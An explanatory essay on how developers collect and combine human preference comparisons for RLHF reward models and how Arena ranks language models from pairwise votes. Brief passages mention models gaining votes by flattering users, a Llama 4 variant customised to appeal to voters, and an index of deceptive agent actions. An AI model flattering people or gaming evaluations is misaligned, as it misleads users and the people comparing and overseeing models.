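Some later descriptions of this procedure are inexact. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of AI developers' documents, quotes the rule correctly but wrongly infers that Anthropic kept only preferences where the chosen option was "considerably better", when one step above the weakest level was enough. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, says workers chose the more helpful or harmless response, but according to the original paper, they chose the more harmful one when producing the harmlessness data. Someone who relied on the later description when using that data could train a model to prefer harmful responses.

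For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt and compared responses from two versions of the model. They had to choose one and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The last rating also covered cases where they were unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches so that it could update the reward models for each new version of the chatbot.

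Meta also excluded from its safety data every example in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people should prefer safer responses. The remaining data therefore doesn't show how often annotators preferred the unsafe response.

### What to do with weak preferences

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta used degrees of preference in the loss. It subtracted a margin, m, from the difference between the two scores:

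loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The margin is larger for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". In the earlier example, where the chosen output scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the two scores further apart. *Llama 2* reports that margins can make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses clearly differ.

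Margins change what the scores mean, however. The formula inside the logarithm is the same as Rao and Kupper's formula for a win when ties are possible, with m in place of ln θ. If two outputs have equal scores and the margin is 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of winning. In Rao and Kupper's model, the other 46% is the chance of a tie, but Meta's annotators could not declare a tie. The margin is therefore better understood as a way to spread the scores out, and a gap between two of these scores doesn't convert directly into a probability that people will prefer one output.

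Weak preferences are hard to predict. On new helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness model picked the same response as the annotator 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated one response "significantly better". The figure was 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the weakest level, which is little better than chance. The annotators might not have repeated many of those weakest preferences if asked again.

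That could justify Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest preferences, but Stiennon and colleagues found that a similar step, dropping uncertain answers, did harm. Their result comes from one set of summaries and may not apply to conversations, but a developer who wants to discard weak preferences should first check that doing so improves the reward model.

The procedures also influence each other because developers reuse data. Meta trained its reward models on a mixture that included Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's summary comparisons and more than a million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These models therefore learned partly from judgements that Anthropic had already filtered by strength of preference.

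### More than two outputs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's labellers picked the best of four outputs. The aim was to spread the effort of reading the prompt across all four, but how much effort this saves depends on the task.

*Llama 2* lists average lengths for several datasets in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the summary data from Stiennon and colleagues, a prompt averages 336 tokens and a summary 35, so showing four summaries instead of two would add about 17% to the reading. In Meta's data, a prompt averages 31 tokens and a response 234, so showing four responses instead of two would nearly double the reading, not counting earlier turns of the conversation.

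Meta chose pairs mainly to cover as many different prompts as possible. That makes sense when prompts are short and responses are long. By the same reasoning, because summaries are shorter than the posts they summarize, Stiennon and colleagues could have shown more than two summaries of each post with little extra reading, though comparing them would still have taken effort.

The 2019 loss treats the answer as a single choice among four:

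loss = −ln[e^r(x, best) / Σ e^r(x, yᵢ)]

where the sum covers all four outputs. The fraction is called a softmax, and it is the same as the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. Suppose the network gives B, D, A and C scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.6, and the labeller picks B. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.52 and the loss is 0.65. Training pushes B's score up by an amount proportional to 0.48 and pushes D, A and C down by 0.23, 0.16 and 0.09. D gets the largest push down because it was B's closest rival, although the labeller gave no opinion about whether D was better or worse than A and C.

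Labellers had to pick one of four outputs, so the data contain no ties. OpenAI used about 5,000 of these choices to teach a model a style of writing and 60,000 to teach it to summarise.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow on human preferences. Raters saw between two and five possible replies and picked the best. Of the roughly 50,000 comparisons that the researchers collected for Sparrow, 65% had four replies. The researchers then added 23,412 pairs from an earlier project. In the combined data, 47% of comparisons had two replies and 44% had four, so neither format made up a majority.

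The researchers then changed the format again before training:

1. They paired the chosen reply with each reply that the rater had not chosen, so a choice among four produced three pairs.
2. To each pair they added a distractor, a random reply from an unrelated conversation.
3. They trained the reward model to pick the chosen reply out of the three, using the softmax loss.

The distractors taught the reward model to give low scores to off-topic replies. With them included, the model learned partly from comparisons that no person had made.

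Some raters could declare a tie, and the loss then treated every reply as equally likely to be the best. Raters could also mark all the replies as bad, and the researchers then calculated the loss as if there were an extra reply with a score of 0. The model could lower this loss by giving all the real replies scores below 0. For example, if three bad replies have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the loss is 1.85. If all three scores fall by 3, the loss is 0.24, although the gaps between the scores are the same.

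This partly solves a problem with ordinary comparisons, which can't show whether all the outputs are poor. The solution is only partial because the training also kept the average score close to 0. A score below 0 therefore means an output is worse than average, and the average output may be bad.

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it described its comparison data as "two or more model responses ranked by quality". OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. The announcement leaves out how many responses trainers usually saw, how OpenAI handled ties and which loss it used, though InstructGPT's averaged pairwise loss is a reasonable guess.

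### A case where researchers did compute a ranking

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts and replies and ranked the replies to each prompt, as Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. Several volunteers ranked the same replies, so the researchers combined the rankings into one.

They used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman devised. Suppose seven volunteers rank three replies. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. The method works as follows:

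1. Count the votes for each pair. Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A.
2. Start with the strongest majorities and accept each result unless it would create a cycle. Here the method accepts A over B and B over C.
3. Skip C over A, because it would complete a cycle.
4. Read off the order, which is A, B, C.

The researchers then split the combined order into all its pairs and trained the reward model with the same averaged loss as InstructGPT. In the example, one training pair ranks A over C, although four of the seven volunteers preferred C. The loss also gives that pair the same weight as one on which everyone agreed. Training on each volunteer's ranking separately would have preserved the information about how they disagreed.

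How often this mattered depends on the number of replies, because with only two, the method is a majority vote and no cycle is possible. Köpf and colleagues write that volunteers saw "two or more" replies, but their listed settings allow at most two replies per message and require three rankings. The settings changed during the project, so volunteers may have ranked longer lists at other times.

Another weakness of the method is that, with longer lists and only three volunteers, the result can depend on how the software chooses between equally strong majorities. If all three volunteers rank every reply without ties, each majority in a cycle of three replies is two to one, so strength can't determine which one to skip.

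OpenAssistant also differed from the other chatbots in that its volunteers ranked replies written by people, while its reward model later had to score replies written by a language model. Reinforcement learning improved the chatbot on some tests but not on others, whereas OpenAI had reported consistent gains for InstructGPT. Köpf and colleagues suspect that the use of human-written replies in the rankings is part of the reason.

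### Practice since 2024

For tasks with images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three sources of preference pairs, only one of which is a direct human comparison. For the first, annotators compared two outputs, chose one and gave a rating on a seven-point scale. They could also correct mistakes in the chosen output. For the second, a language model inserted subtle errors into good answers, such as a wrong object or a slip in a calculation, and Meta used the damaged version as the rejected output. The third source was rejection sampling, in which developers generate many outputs and keep the best. Meta used the discarded outputs as rejected examples.

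An answer with an inserted error is a reliable example of a worse answer, but it may be easy to recognize. A reward model could learn to spot inserted errors without learning to choose between two answers that are wrong in different ways, or between two correct answers that differ in style.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons of general, scientific, programming and multilingual answers. Each compares two responses from different models. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-level scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. They also had to give a reason in one or two sentences and could not use language models to help them.

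The researchers then combined the judgements:

1. They removed the pair if anyone had said that neither response was valid.
2. They kept the three judgements that agreed most closely with each other.
3. They removed the pair if those three judgements were still more than two points apart.
4. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.
5. They left pairs with a result of 0 out of reward model training, but included them in the public dataset.

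These steps can hide disagreement or discard a majority preference. Suppose five people answer −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The final preference favors the second response and doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the first. If three people answer −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the researchers treat the pair as a tie and don't train on it, even though two of the three preferred the first response. A majority vote like OpenAssistant's would have turned the same answers into a training pair.

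Removing outliers and pairs with large disagreements makes the annotators look more consistent than they were. Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.89, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They credit this partly to careful recruitment and partly to the filtering. Because the figure describes the cleaned data, it isn't comparable with the agreement between annotators in the OpenAI studies.

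How strongly annotators prefer one response over another may also depend on which company manages them. Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, scientific and programming tasks, and their combined judgements clustered around −2 and 2. The company Translated managed those for the multilingual tasks, and their judgements clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike. Either way, leaving out judgements of 0 probably removes a larger share of the multilingual data.

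Reward models trained on the dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model can identify the better answer. Those scores were about ten percentage points above the best previous results. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using several annotators per pair, because the dataset also had harder prompts, more specialists and more languages than its predecessor.

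### Where machines replaced the annotators

Developers began using AI judges before these newer datasets appeared. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic used human comparisons to train models to be helpful and AI feedback to train them to be harmless. According to Wang and colleagues, two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, relied on GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They describe this as an improvement on poor human annotation, but a reward model trained on such data also learns the judge's mistakes. GPT-4 chose the right answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on high-quality human judgements. It also tended to prefer its own answers. These results are for an old model, and newer judges may do much better.

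AI judges make it practical to rank longer lists of responses side by side. *Are You Sure?* (2024) prompts a language model to describe each response's strengths and weaknesses in fewer than 40 words, then rank all the responses at once, with ties allowed.

*TaP* (2025) had 65 language models answer each prompt, which would have made 2,080 pairs, too many even for an AI judge to compare. It sorted the answers into five clusters of similar texts and kept one from each, which left ten pairs. It always included GPT-4's answer among the five so that every prompt had at least one good answer. The choice of outputs can therefore shape the data before any judging takes place. If GPT-4's answer nearly always wins, its four pairs show little about how people or judges would choose between answers closer in quality.

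For some tasks, developers no longer need a judge. Wang and colleagues point to work on mathematics, logic and competitive programming in which a rule checks whether the answer is correct and supplies the reward. No rule can determine whether a story is engaging, however, and they note that the same work stresses that human feedback still matters where no such check exists.

Less is publicly known about what the leading closed laboratories do. In 2025 Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, although these companies had access to the strongest models. That is good evidence that the companies found human work worth paying for, but it isn't clear from this whether the specialists compared pairs, ranked lists or did other annotation, such as writing example answers.

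### Do developers turn comparisons into Elo scores?

Some popular accounts of RLHF describe an extra step between collecting comparisons and training the reward model. Hugging Face's 2022 explainer, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, suggests having people compare two outputs at a time. It then says that "an Elo system can be used to generate a ranking" of models and outputs, and that such rankings "are normalized into a scalar reward signal for training". Other introductions also say that Elo turns people's rankings into scores for outputs.

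None of the procedures described above involves calculating an Elo rating for each output and then training the reward model to predict it. Several of the papers use the word "Elo", but with other meanings.

Christiano and colleagues use Elo only as an analogy, the comparison with chess ratings mentioned earlier.

Sparrow's training procedure comes closest to the popular description. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the reward model predicts an "*Elo* preference score" for each reply. The model learned to predict this score from raters' choices through the softmax loss, rather than from Elo labels that the researchers had calculated beforehand. The paper also calls these models Bradley–Terry models.

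Anthropic's researchers calculated Elo scores to compare whole models. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their responses, and the researchers fitted Elo scores to the resulting win rates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives a formula for converting between the two kinds of score:

difference in Elo score ≈ 174 × difference in reward model score

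One unit of reward equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, because Elo assigns 400 points to a tenfold increase in the odds. The researchers describe the two scores as conceptually interchangeable, but they used different names to distinguish crowdworkers' preferences from the reward model's predictions.

Köpf and colleagues likewise report Elo scores for their finished chatbots. The scores came from a leaderboard with AI judges. They are also the only researchers here who computed a ranking of individual outputs from several people's judgements before training, using the ranked pairs method.

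The popular description is therefore right about the mathematics but misleading about the order of the steps. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss produces scores that work like Elo ratings, but it learns them directly from the comparisons, without anyone rating the outputs first. Hugging Face may have combined this with the use of Elo to track successive versions of a model, which its explainer mentions later. The explainer says only that an Elo system "can" be used, which is true.

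A separate Elo step would usually add nothing. Suppose every output starts at 1000 points, the step size is 32 and each output appears in only one comparison, as is typical of training data. Every winner then finishes on 1016 and every loser on 984. A brilliant answer that beat a good one gets the same rating as a poor answer that beat a terrible one, because the ratings show only whether an output won or lost, not which opponent it faced. A reward model trained to predict these ratings would be much like the classifier described earlier, which learns to tell winners from losers.

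Elo labels could be more informative if annotators compared the same outputs many times, but then the ratings would depend on the order of the comparisons. A developer may have trained a reward model on Elo labels without saying so. ChatGPT's announcement, for instance, doesn't describe the loss.

Rankings of outputs are more common after the reward model has been trained. Before replying, Sparrow could generate eight candidates, four of them based on search results, and show the user the one with the highest combined score for preference and rule-following. Meta generated several responses to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward and trained Llama 2 to imitate it. In both cases the order came from the reward model's scores rather than from people comparing those outputs.

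### The procedures compared

The last column shows whether researchers computed a ranking of outputs from several judgements before training. A list ordered by one annotator doesn't count.

| Procedure | Outputs shown | What went on record | Ties and degrees of preference | What the reward model learned from | Ranking computed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 2 video clips | Winner, "equal" or "can't compare" | "Equal" counted half for each; "can't compare" left out | Pairs | No |
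| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | 4 | Best output | No ties | Softmax over all four | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | Nine-point confidence scale | Confidence not used in the loss | Pairs | No |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 4 to 9 | Full order, plus separate ratings | Tied pairs left out | All pairs in a list, averaged | No |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 2 | Choice and its strength | Weakest preferences left out; the rest weighted equally | Pairs | No |
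| Sparrow, 2022 | 2 to 5 | Best reply, sometimes a tie, or "all bad" | Tie: all equally likely; "all bad": an imaginary reply wins | Softmax over the best reply, one other and a distractor | No |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 or more | Order | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 2 or more, written by people | Orders from several volunteers | Size of the majority not used in the loss | All pairs in the combined order, averaged | Yes, by ranked pairs |
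| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 2 | Choice and one of four degrees | Degree sets the margin | Pairs with a margin | No |
| Llama 3, image tasks, 2024 | 2 | Choice, seven-point rating and optional corrections | Rating recorded with each choice | Human pairs, inserted errors and unselected outputs | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 2 | Three to five judgements from −3 to 3 | Closest three averaged; results of 0 left out | Pairs with a clear average preference | No |

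## Ranking whole models from people's votes

Developers rarely compute a ranking before training a reward model, but a public leaderboard exists to publish one. The largest leaderboard built from people's pairwise votes is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, a research group with members at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in May 2023, and Arena has since become a company. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 language models on its main text leaderboard, using 9,241,799 votes.

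### From a prompt to a published rank

Arena's *FAQ* and its public logs of changes describe the procedure:

1. A user types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it.
2. The user votes for one answer or calls it a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes that people cast when they already know the names don't count.
3. Arena discards some votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), limiting very common prompts removed about 10% of votes, and removing conversations in which users tried to find out which model they were talking to affected less than 4%. Another filter removes users whose votes look arbitrary.
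4. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the remaining votes, giving less weight to each vote between models that meet often.
5. It calculates an interval for each score and the range of ranks consistent with all the intervals.

Arena picks the models for each battle at random, but not always with equal odds. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave extra appearances for new and leading models as an example of these adjustments. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% include only public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard.

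These five entries come from Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026:

| Place | Company | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 21 | Google | 1487 ± 3 | 132,181 | 13 to 31 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9 to 50 |

Arena finds a model's worst possible rank by counting how many other models have intervals that reach above the bottom of that model's interval. For Meta's model the bottom is 1505, and seven others reach above it, so it could be eighth. Arena finds the best possible rank in the same way, from the top of the interval. Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap.

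The differences in quality are smaller than the ranks suggest. By the Elo formula, a model with a 4-point lead should win 50.6% of votes, counting ties as half. The leader should win only about 62% of votes against the model in 100th place, which had a score of 1439.

### Why Arena stopped using running Elo updates

At first, LMSYS updated Elo ratings after every vote. A large step size let new models rise quickly but made all the ratings less stable. LMSYS then shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders and averaged the ratings, as described earlier. The averaged scores were stable, but the intervals were too wide because LMSYS also calculated them from the shuffled runs.

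In December 2023, LMSYS switched to a Bradley–Terry fit because most of the models never changed. The ranking stayed almost the same, but the confidence intervals became more informative, with wider ones for new models with few votes.

Because the new method assumes a model's strength is fixed, LMSYS also stopped pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies people would prefer the March version 57% of the time. LMSYS warned that the two versions had faced different users and opponents. It brought the March version back to check, and that version was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

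### How style adjustment works

People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for answer length and for the number of headers, bold passages and list items. It adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = s_A − s_B + β₁ · (difference in length) + β₂ · (difference in headers) + …

The fit estimates the β values, which measure how much each feature helps, together with the models' scores.

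Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, so its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. A's answers are usually longer, and across all votes a length difference of that size multiplies the odds of winning by 1.3. Dividing 1.5 by 1.3 gives adjusted odds of 1.15 to 1, or a 54% chance of winning with answers of equal length. The fit can separate length from quality because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others.

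The adjustment can also remove too much, because thorough answers tend to be longer and some of the apparent effect of length may come from people rewarding content. It corrects only for the listed features, so a model could still gain votes by flattering users. The effects of style also vary between tasks. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that they differed for answers based on web searches and returned to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit for that leaderboard.

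Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-model conversations into battles between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. For each bias, Arena added a term to the formula before including the votes.

### What changes when the items are models

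Annotators who rank outputs can all judge the same texts, but nearly every vote on Arena concerns a new prompt and two new answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which presents a set of Arena votes, notes that prompts are almost never reused across pairs of models. A model's score is therefore an average over the prompts people happened to submit, and the ranking can change when the prompts do.

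Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time on programming prompts and 45% of the time on everything else. If 40% of prompts are about programming, A wins 51% of votes overall and ranks first. If the share falls to 30%, A wins 49.5% and ranks second, although neither model has changed. A is the better choice for programming in both cases.

Arena's mix of prompts changes over time. The battles it added in 2026 have longer, harder prompts and involve more programming, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it included these battles.

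The average may also be a poor measure of how well models do difficult work. Arena describes its text leaderboard as showing which model is best at "everyday chat". Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February 2026, scored 1503 in November with its high setting. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released months after Opus 4.6, scored 1502. The newer model may be much better at hard tasks that few people bring to a chat site. Only 5.5% of prompts met the standard for the expert leaderboard that LMArena introduced in November 2025.

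Ties affect the scores too. Leaving them out of the leaderboard removes about a quarter of the top models' votes and widens the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36. The first eight models keep their order.

### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

In the shuffling test described earlier, *Elo Uncovered* found that the ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the time. When the two were nearly equal, their ratings kept crossing, and the researchers had to average about 100 shuffled runs to get a stable result.

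In another test, *Elo Uncovered* simulated three models, where A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With a step size of 1, the average of 100 runs wrongly rated C above B, 1361 to 1343. With a step size of 16, it rated B above C, 1341 to 1333. So the step size can affect the order even after shuffling. But a true win rate of 51% is hard for any method to detect, because in 1,000 votes the weaker model would win the majority about a quarter of the time.

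In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared four methods on real votes: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko is a version of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating. In the Markov chain method, a random process moves between models, tending towards winners, and the models it visits most often rank highest. They used 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 votes per model, and 2,858 votes from SLAM, a tool that gave each of 11 models about 500 comparisons.

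The first test checked whether each ranking kept three models in order when a majority preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. The second test fitted each method to three-quarters of the votes and measured how well it predicted the rest, using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Chains kept in order: Arena / SLAM | F1 score: Arena / SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% / 56.7% | 0.82 / 0.87 |
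| Elo | 68.2% / 52.5% | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% / 53.3% | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% / 51.7% | 0.77 / 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry preserved the most chains, while Elo made the best predictions on the uneven Arena data. Daynauth and colleagues think Bradley–Terry overestimates models that win very often. On the SLAM data, where models had similar numbers of votes, the methods predicted about equally well.

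However, the prediction scores for Arena are hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo won 12,288 comparisons and lost 3,979, so always predicting that it would win should give an F1 score of about 0.86 on single votes. Elo scored 0.95 for this model, so the test may have measured something easier than predicting single votes, such as which model usually wins each pairing. I doubt a leaderboard would gain much by going back to Elo, since the Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings had a correlation of 0.94 on the same Arena votes.

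### How few votes can decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang et al. (2026) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes (three in every 100,000) was enough. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust. Rankings from AI judges were no more or less fragile overall than those from crowds of people.

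These are the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would rarely matter. The percentage also makes the result look stranger than it is, because most votes on a leaderboard don't involve the top two models. In the November 2026 table, removing one win would lower the leader's score by roughly 0.08 points, so removing about 50 wins would erase its 4-point lead. Those wins are only 0.0005% of all votes, but more than 1% of the leader's own.

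The intervals already show that first place is uncertain in a case like this. Huang et al.'s method also finds the votes responsible, so that someone can inspect them for mistakes or manipulation.

### The dispute over private testing

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the publicly downloadable version.

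*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made broader criticisms later that month. It reported that some companies privately tested several versions of their models and published only selected scores. It also reported that makers of closed models got more data from Arena than makers of open ones, which could help them tune their models to Arena's voters, and that Arena had retired many models without notifying their developers.

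A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. With around 1,000 votes, a score has an interval of about ±20 points. If the company tests ten equally good versions, the highest score will be about 16 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and third place in the table. Using only votes cast after release would remove this advantage, but the company would still benefit from choosing the version that Arena's users actually prefer, which may not be the best version for other people.

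Arena's current rules deal with part of this. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Once testing of a public model begins, its developer cannot stop the testing or withhold the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But companies can still test several private versions and receive conversation data from those tests. Arena argues that companies try many versions before a release anyway, and that testing them on Arena gives the public a say. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, so it has a reason to please them.

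Arena says its weighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears. Weighting can correct for an uneven choice of opponents, but not for selective publication or for data that a company has already used for training. It also widens the intervals, as LMArena acknowledged when it introduced the current scheme in July 2025.

### Letting a reward model vote

In July 2026, Arena began publishing provisional scores, called AutoEval, for new models that don't yet have enough human votes. It trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. The new model answers prompts from real battles, and the reward model compares those answers with the ones other models gave. Arena then combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models and fits scores as usual.

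Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the reward model's training data ended. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their human scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap exceeded 15. That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly, but many of the leading models are less than 10 points apart.

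Arena has started to measure some things that votes can miss. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, added in July, and an index of unauthorised and deceptive actions by AI agents, added in October.

### Checking a ranking of models

Overlapping intervals make the order of two models less certain, but one model may still be better. Google's leading model and Meta's third-place model have intervals that just overlap, at 1526 ± 10 and 1511 ± 6. If the errors are independent, the 15-point difference has an interval of about ±12, so Google's model is probably better. With 427 models, however, about 21 of the 95% intervals should miss the true score by chance.

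A large vote total can still leave few votes for each pair of models. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so its 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair, and many pairs of old and new models have never been compared. With 100 votes, a win rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. When two models have been compared often, a reader can check the actual result against the one their scores predict.

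An analyst can test how sensitive the scores are to individual votes by refitting them without the most influential votes. Leaving out each user's votes in turn is also worthwhile, since a person with unusual tastes may vote hundreds of times.

An analyst should also check whether the votes contain more cycles than chance would produce. Daynauth and colleagues found no statistically significant inconsistency in their data, and in the analysis of 15,001 Arena votes described earlier, the cyclic part was small. Neither result suggests that cycles greatly distort the overall order.

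Finally, readers should check the ranking for the kind of prompt they care about, though each kind has fewer votes. On one such leaderboard in November 2026, Arena's top model had only 605 votes and an interval of ±25. A smaller leaderboard for a single language, in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), ranked a model first based on 377 votes, with possible ranks from 1 to 23.
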